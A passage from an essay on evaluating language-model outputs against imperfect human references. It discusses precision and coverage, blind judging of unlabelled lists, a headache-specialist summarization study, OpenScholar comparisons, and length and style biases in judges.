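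| The model | 15 | 6 | 14 | 40% | 60% | 48% |
| The weaker model | 8 | 6 | 6 | 75% | 60% | 67% |

The weaker model reported eight fewer true findings and one more fabricated one, but its F1 is 19 points higher. If A's lists always had such gaps, adding more reports would only make the evaluator more certain of the wrong ranking.

If only coverage is measured, the two models score the same, which is still wrong. Coverage can also mislead when the length of the list is limited. If a model may list only 10 findings, it might drop A's remark about late ambulances to make room for the faulty batch of rail, which A missed. Its list would then be better, but its coverage would be lower.

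Fixed fields have the same problem in a milder form. A perfect model scores 89% against a human extraction with 11% errors, while a model that made all the same mistakes would score 100%. That is unlikely, but a model that learned from similar human extractions might reproduce some of the extractors' habits. This seems to have happened with the old news references, where GPT-3 scored lower than models trained to imitate the references, although readers preferred GPT-3's summaries.

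A flawed reference is safest for comparing models that are clearly worse than the person who wrote it, because most of their differences from it will be real mistakes. As models improve, a growing share of the differences will come from mistakes or omissions in the reference. To find out whether this affects a ranking, an evaluator can check both models' unmatched items against the source and add the valid ones to the reference. Checking only one model's items would favour that model. Having a second expert analyse a few of the documents would also help show whether the same model wins against a different reference.

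### Judging both lists without labels

An evaluator can also have the reference judged alongside the model's list instead of treating the reference as the answer. A third expert receives A's list, the model's list and the inquiry's report, and judges both lists without knowing who wrote them. A's mistakes then count against A, and the model gets credit for finding what A missed.

Lozano, Ihara and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, did something similar with summaries of medical research. Ten specialists, averaging almost 22 years' experience, each answered one clinical question in 200 to 300 words. Three models from 2024 or early 2025 answered the same questions after searching for research abstracts. Each specialist then judged the four unlabelled answers to each of five questions that other specialists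 had answered. They scored each answer by deducting one point from 10 for each flaw in correctness, completeness or conciseness, and rated usefulness separately.

| | Specialists | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 9.14 | 9.12 | 8.16 | 8.56 |
| Completeness | 8.86 | 8.40 | 8.26 | 7.86 |
| Conciseness | 9.52 | 9.52 | 8.76 | 8.48 |
| Usefulness | 8.14 | 7.34 | 6.60 | 6.12 |

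The specialists' summaries scored highest, tying with Sonnet's on conciseness, and were the favourite in 26 of 50 evaluations. None of the differences from Sonnet was statistically significant, but with only 10 questions, this is weak evidence that the two are equally good. The gap in usefulness was 0.8 points and came close to significance (*p* = 0.057).

The judges may also have recognised their colleagues' work. Lozano and colleagues conclude that the human summary was sometimes hard to identify, but judges picked it out of four summaries 64% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Some judges noticed typing errors, and others noticed that a model had called its own answer a systematic review. Specialists may well read a summary more generously if they believe a colleague wrote it. However, the invitation asked the writers to avoid opinions that might be too controversial,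 and several judges valued expert opinion, so the study may have put the human summaries at a slight disadvantage.

Tests of OpenScholar had a different result. OpenScholar is an open-source system that searches 45 million papers and cites the ones it uses, according to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026). Ai2, a research institute, built it with the University of Washington, and *Nature* published the study in February 2026. According to a press release from Nature Asia (2026), OpenScholar's answers were more helpful than those of expert annotators around 50% to 70% of the time. The University of Washington's *OpenScholar matches human experts in synthesizing and citing scientific research* gives 51%, the result for the smaller version of the system, which is close to an even split. The version that used GPT-4o reached 70%, a clear preference for its answers.

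The two studies don't contradict each other. The headache study compared models with senior specialists writing about their own field, while Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026) describes the people compared with OpenScholar as PhD students and postdocs. The systems, subjects and answer lengths also differed. OpenScholar's answers averaged 706 or 1,447 words, depending on the version, and the humans' averaged 424. In the headache study, judges could deduct points for an overly long answer but never did so for Sonnet.

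Length is hard to handle because it is both a bias and a real advantage. An answer of 1,447 words has room for more papers, caveats and detail, and a researcher starting on a new subject may be right to prefer it. But judges may also take length as a sign of effort, and someone who wants a quick answer would have to read more than three times as much. Giving every writer the same word limit removes most of the difference, though it then tests how well they choose what to include. It is better to match the limit to how people will use the answers than to remove length from the comparison.

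Style can affect the result similarly. A model may write smoother sentences and tidier headings than a hurried expert, and judges may mistake this for better analysis. For lists like those in the derailment example, the evaluator can have an editor rewrite every item as one plain sentence without correcting the content. Judges can then mark whether each item is supported and whether it is important before choosing the better list. Asking them afterwards who wrote each list would show how well the editing hid this. If only the judges who guessed correctly preferred the expert's list, the evaluator would have reason to suspect that they were judging the author.

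Even when judges can't tell which answer is the model's, their preferences only measure its quality relative to the expert's. If they prefer the model's answer 51% of the time, that is impressive if the expert's answer was excellent, but means little if the expert had half an hour and didn't know the subject. Judges can also overlook anything missing from both lists. If neither A nor the model mentions that the signaller's telephone was out of order, a judge who reads only the two lists can't know about it, and even one who reads the whole report may not look for it without a reason.
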